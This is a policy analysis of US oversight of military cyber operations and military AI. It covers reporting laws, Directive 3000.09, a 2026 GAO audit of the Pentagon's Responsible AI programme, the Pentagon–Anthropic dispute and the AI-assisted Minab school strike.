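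The facts could easily matter more than the framing. *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (Georgia Tech, 2024) describes a survey of 2,025 people in which support for retaliation fell as the government became less certain who was to blame. At 70 percent certainty, Norland's leaders would have some reason to wait. But if the hackers had also entered a network that carried nuclear warnings, waiting would seem much riskier under any of the four framings.

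In the worst version, nobody notices the tampering. Norland's aircraft bomb a warehouse that turns out to be full of refugees, and Sudria's leaders take the strike for a deliberate massacre. They may not know that their own hackers caused the error. A crisis channel would let Norland explain, but Norland would need evidence that Sudria could believe. Careful records of the training data would help provide it, and a clean copy of the model would let Norland's staff keep working while its leaders decided what to do.

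## Who oversees military cyber operations and military AI

American military cyber operations have their own chapter of federal law, which covers who may order them and how soon Congress must hear about them. The rules for military AI are mostly Pentagon policies, and the Pentagon can change or waive many of them by itself.

### Cyber operations since 2018

From 2012 to 2018, a secret directive from President Obama required several departments to review plans for military cyberattacks abroad. The State Department could object that an operation would offend an ally, for example, and an intelligence agency could object that it would expose a source. Operations likely to have significant consequences needed the president's approval. Critics thought this process was far too slow for targets that could disappear overnight.

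In August 2018 President Trump replaced the directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. The memo is classified, but the Pentagon's top lawyer said in 2020 that it lets the president delegate "well-defined authorities" to the Defense Secretary for time-sensitive cyber operations. The secretary can then approve operations within those limits without taking each one to the White House.

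Congress changed the law in the same month. American law defines covert action as government activity meant to influence events abroad while hiding the government's role. The president must approve it in a written finding and inform the intelligence committees. "Traditional military activities" are exempt, but lawyers had argued for years over whether secret cyber operations qualified, since they were so new. Section 394 of Title 10, the part of federal law on the armed forces, now says that clandestine military operations in cyberspace count as traditional military activities, so they need no presidential finding. This fits the idea of cyberspace as a domain, because it treats secret scouting and preparation in computer networks like the secret scouting and preparation that armies and navies have always done.

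In return, the Pentagon has to report to the congressional committees that authorise and fund defence.

| Law | What the committees receive | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Section 395 | Written notice of each sensitive military cyber operation | 48 hours afterwards |
| Section 396 | Written notice when forces use a cyber capability as a weapon | 48 hours afterwards |
| Section 396 | Combined results of legal reviews of cyber weapons | Every quarter |
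| Defence act for fiscal year 2020 | Notice that the president has delegated new cyber powers to the secretary | 15 days afterwards |

Broadly, an operation is sensitive if it is meant to have effects outside the places where the United States is already fighting and carries at least a medium risk of something like collateral damage, political retaliation or unwanted discovery. Training exercises and covert actions are exempt, though covert actions have their own reporting rules.

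Cyber Command used its new freedom. In March 2021 Paul Nakasone told senators that it had carried out more than two dozen operations to protect the 2020 election from foreign interference. The reporting line is clear, because one commander runs the operations, one secretary approves them and a few committees hear about them within days. But the committees hear only afterwards and in secret, and the Pentagon itself judges whether a risk is medium or low. The committees can cut funds or demand changes, but they can't stop a particular operation. The executive branch probably gained more freedom than Congress gained control, although Congress now learns much more than it did.

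The duty to report didn't depend on domain status. A 2013 law also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of lethal or capture operations outside declared war zones. Special operations forces often carry these out, and special operations have never been a domain. Congress only had to define a type of operation and set a deadline. It could do the same for AI whether or not the military treats AI as a domain, though it would first have to decide what counts as an AI operation.

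### The rules for military AI

The best-known American rule on military AI is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban them or require a person to approve each attack.

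Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews. The Deputy Secretary can waive the reviews in urgent cases. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as crew-supervised guns that shoot down missiles aimed at a ship. The directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities.

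Congress now requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes the directive, and to report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. By comparison, the Pentagon must report a cyber operation within 48 hours.

The larger gap concerns decision-support software. When an officer picks a target from a list ranked by Maven and sends an aircraft to bomb it, the aircraft doesn't count as an autonomous weapon under the directive, because a human selected the target.

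Legal reviews may also miss some military AI. Before the armed forces use a new weapon, Pentagon lawyers check whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether forces can aim it at a military target. These questions suit a bomb, which stays the same for decades. But a program that ranks targets may not count as a weapon, and a supplier may replace the model inside it several times a year.

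Testing should catch some of the errors that lawyers can't. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to check independently whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. The director reports to Congress as well as to the secretary. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts that roughly halved the office's staff, saying some of its work was redundant.

The defence act for fiscal year 2026 created several new bodies and rules, according to a Congressional Research Service summary. Under section 1533, a team from across the Pentagon must write common standards for assessing AI models, covering performance, testing, security and compliance with the department's ethical principles. Section 1512 requires a security policy for all of the department's AI, including protection against poisoned training data. Section 1532 bans AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek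 and from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with some exceptions.

Section 1535 sets up the AI Futures Steering Committee, a senior panel on more advanced AI that is supposed to shape the department's strategy, study the technology's effects and work out what resources it requires. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks of Indiana asked the panel to identify China's most influential AI figures and investigate what sabotage of advanced AI systems might look like, according to Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026). In these requests, Banks treats AI as a strategic asset. The panel is a planning body, so it is unlikely to catch a bad target recommendation.

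None of these provisions requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when an AI system goes wrong. In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee proposed a reporting system for AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Bryan Clark told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the proposal aimed to make Pentagon leaders legally responsible for telling Congress when a model operates outside legal bounds. A related House amendment would extend Pentagon policy to software that supports or recommends decisions on the use of force, filling the gap in Directive 3000.09. The Senate committee proposed a review process with a list of prohibited uses and a central record of incidents. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

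Jack Shanahan, who once led the Joint AI Center, said at a conference on 11 June 2026 that he understood the military's instinct to ask outsiders to leave it alone, but now thought Congress had to pass laws on AI. Paul Scharre agreed, and wanted a general framework loose enough for the Pentagon to keep up with the technology. Both worried about relying on policy, which a secretary can withdraw with a memo.

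### The October 2026 audit

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined how well the Pentagon's own rules were working. Its report *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, covers "Responsible AI", the department's programme for making AI safe and trustworthy. The programme grew out of ethical principles from 2020, and in 2022 the Pentagon divided the work into 64 tasks. The CDAO, now the Super Intelligence Office, writes the guidance, and the services and agencies carry out most of it.

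CDAO officials told the auditors that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, but they were still collecting information and thought the real number was probably higher. Axios reports that the Pentagon had logged more than 685 AI projects in 2022. Projects and uses aren't the same thing, so the figures don't show a decline. But they suggest that the department has no stable way to count its AI systems, which makes it hard to know whether anyone has checked them all.

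In the summer of 2025, GAO surveyed ten organisations, including the Pentagon's five armed services, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Each answered questions about one use of AI, such as recognising targets automatically. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* and Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) give the main results.

| Question | Result |
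| --- | --- |
| Had the organisation set up an oversight body, or started to? | 9 of 10 had |
| Would it monitor the system's output continuously after deployment? | 7 would, 3 did not know |
| Had it identified operational risks? | 6 had, 4 had not |
| Did any requirements for the system match the Responsible AI principles? | 4 reported none |

Ten examples can't represent 378, and GAO warned against generalising from them. Still, three of the organisations couldn't tell the auditor whether anyone would keep monitoring the output of systems they knew about.

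The central programme was doing worse. The council that coordinates Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter setting out responsibilities or how often it should meet. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four organisations said they had problems during the gap that the council could have helped with. The CDAO had permission to fill ten Responsible AI posts, one of them for an ethicist, and had filled three by February 2026. It thought it was unlikely to fill the rest while the Pentagon was restructuring the office. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks were unfinished.

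Some of the problems were practical. The Marine Corps said the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force said companies would not reveal enough about the data and design of their models.

GAO recommended that the CDAO write a charter for the council and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both by email. Neither needs much money or a new law, so the delay was mostly a matter of priorities. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier GAO recommendations on AI.

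### Anthropic and the limits on Claude

In 2026 a supplier, Anthropic, acted as a check on the Pentagon's use of AI, at least for a while. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025 and that its model Claude was at first the only one on the Pentagon's classified network. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept its bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

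The dispute grew from an operation on 3 January to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, while Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. Also in January, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Amodei refused. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this account from the later court opinion.

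On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. By then American forces were using Claude in the war with Iran.

The Pentagon argued that a company shouldn't be able to decide which lawful operations the armed forces carry out. Emil Michael wrote that the episode raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software. Hegseth told senators that Amodei, whom he didn't name, shouldn't have "sole decision-making over what we do", according to Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026). A commander who relies on software in battle has good reason to want to be certain it will work.

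Anthropic said it had no back door or kill switch in Claude. It argued that the government was punishing it for its views on autonomous weapons and surveillance, and had not given the notice required by law. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in its contract terms.

The government had used two laws, and the courts reached different conclusions. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation. She found that officials had acted on "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

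On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority held that the law covers any supplier who might manipulate a product so that it fails to perform, whatever the motive. It accepted that Anthropic meant well, but noted that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at sabotage and deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

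On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

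Anthropic's limits didn't constrain the Pentagon for long. On 1 May it announced agreements for "lawful operational use" with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. The limits were also narrow. Claude helped suggest and rank targets in Iran, and Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare didn't obviously apply because officers approved the strikes.

A supplier's veto is a poor substitute for public oversight, since voters can't remove a company's chief executive and competitors can offer the military looser terms. But the majority's point about new versions applies to every supplier. If each update can change how a model behaves, the armed forces need to test each one, and the Responsible AI office lacks the staff for that kind of work.

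### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was an American war crime.

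In March, investigators began an inquiry into the Iran school strike, and they interviewed service members involved in it. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the US military had delayed a related intelligence review. The military had not officially acknowledged responsibility for the strike by September, when The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reported on changes to Central Command's procedures.

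The fullest account so far comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to officials involved in the unpublished inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the findings. Investigators reportedly found four contributing causes: flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The summary's title mentions only AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but he had no published findings to rely on.

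These reports don't establish what difference AI made. If an intelligence database listed the site as military, a human analyst using the same database might have chosen it too. No AI was involved when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, killing three people. The CIA had misidentified the building, and military databases didn't show the embassy's new location. The CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, so investigators could at least trace the mistake to particular people.

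To do the same for Minab, investigators would need to know what Maven displayed on the day, how old each piece of data was, whether the software warned about its age, and how long people spent reviewing the site. They would also need to know whether the software or a person first put the school on the list. Only the Pentagon has those records. Even with the records, "too much reliance on AI" could mean that an officer ignored a warning, or that commanders had removed the analysts who would normally have checked.

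Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September said that human approval may not keep people in control of AI-supported decisions, because the software leaves them less time to intervene. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that their concern extended beyond weapons that select targets on their own. Minab may turn out to be an example, but the public evidence doesn't yet show how much time anyone spent on the target.

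Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures, partly by using more AI to verify intelligence. This could work well, because a program can easily flag an old photograph or a building that is also on a public list of schools. But if the check and the recommendation depend on the same outdated database, the check will repeat the recommendation's error.

### One recommendation under four framings

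Suppose Maven labels a building as a missile store. An officer accepts the recommendation, an aircraft bombs the building, and it turns out to be a clinic. Whether the military treated AI as a warfighting domain or an enabling technology would affect who had to approve the recommendation and who was accountable for it. The second row of the table is close to current American practice, and the other rows extend existing rules.

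| Framing | Who approves | Who hears about it | Who is accountable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain | The regional commander approves the strike, and an AI commander approves the software | Congress within days, if it wrote a rule like section 395 that covered recommendations | Both commanders |
| Enabling technology | The officer with authority to order the strike | The chain of command, and outsiders only if it tells them | Mainly that officer |
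| Type of force | Senior officials approve the weapon before fielding, if it can attack on its own | Congress, through a yearly report | The officer who launched it and the officials who approved it |
| Strategic asset | Security officials approve the model and its supplier | Counterintelligence staff, if they suspect tampering | The supplier, through its contract |

Treating AI as a warfighting domain would improve oversight only in part. Section 395 covers operations meant to cause effects through cyberspace, such as disabling a foreign server. A rule copied from it would require notice to Congress when American forces corrupted an enemy's model, but not when an American model misled an American pilot during a strike, because the strike would happen in the air. Congress would have to write a separate rule for AI recommendations, and it could do so without creating a domain.

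If militaries treat AI as an enabling technology, the officer who orders a strike is clearly responsible for it, at least formally. A court-martial can punish an officer for carelessness, but it would judge the decision by what the officer reasonably knew at the time. If the screen showed a recent-looking image and a high-confidence label, the officer may have done nothing wrong. The mistake might have begun with whoever let the database go out of date, or with an official who approved the software without enough testing, neither of whom ordered the strike.

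Treating AI as a type of force does the most to involve senior officials in advance, because Directive 3000.09 requires them to approve a weapon. But their review would not apply here, because an officer chose the target. The House amendment might extend a version of that review to decision-support software, which would make a senior official accountable for the program as well as the strike.

Security checks on a strategic asset would help if an enemy had poisoned the data, but they would do very little about an accidental error in an old file.

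### Old safeguards and new ones

In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue that the Pentagon has removed barriers to AI faster than it has built the means to evaluate it, though they call much of the removal long overdue. The January strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any testing, contracting or hiring requirement that isn't in law. In May the number of companies with approved models on the most secret networks rose from one to eight, without a matching increase in testing staff. A presidential memorandum in June called for reliable and controllable AI, but didn't name an office to ensure it or fund the work.

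Kane and Chaudhry also think that deploying AI too quickly can set back its adoption, because troops who don't know how a model fails will learn to distrust it and stop using it. Even with fewer barriers, the department missed its July deadline for showing first versions of its main AI projects.

Some of the safeguards the Pentagon removed had nothing to do with AI. In 2022 it started a programme to reduce harm to civilians, which included mapping where they were before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that current and former officials believed the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year. Their claim is plausible, but nobody can check what would have happened if the programme had continued.

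Supporters of faster deployment reply that delay can also get people killed. If software can warn an aircrew about a missile launcher in seconds, and staff used to take half an hour, every month of extra testing leaves crews with the slower warning. A less scrupulous enemy might also field its own system in the meantime. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told the Washington Examiner that access to the newest commercial models was "long overdue".

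This argument is strong for warnings and supplies, where a mistake usually does less harm than having no help. It is weaker for targeting, because faster strikes save civilians only if they are also more accurate. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in American strikes in Somalia, and reported that harm rose after the AI was introduced. AI may not have caused the rise, since the first Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017.

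The trade-off also depends on the safeguard. A full test of every new model could take months, which might be too long in a war. But checking the date of a satellite image takes a few minutes, and filling seven vacant posts and writing a charter for a council would not have delayed any strikes.
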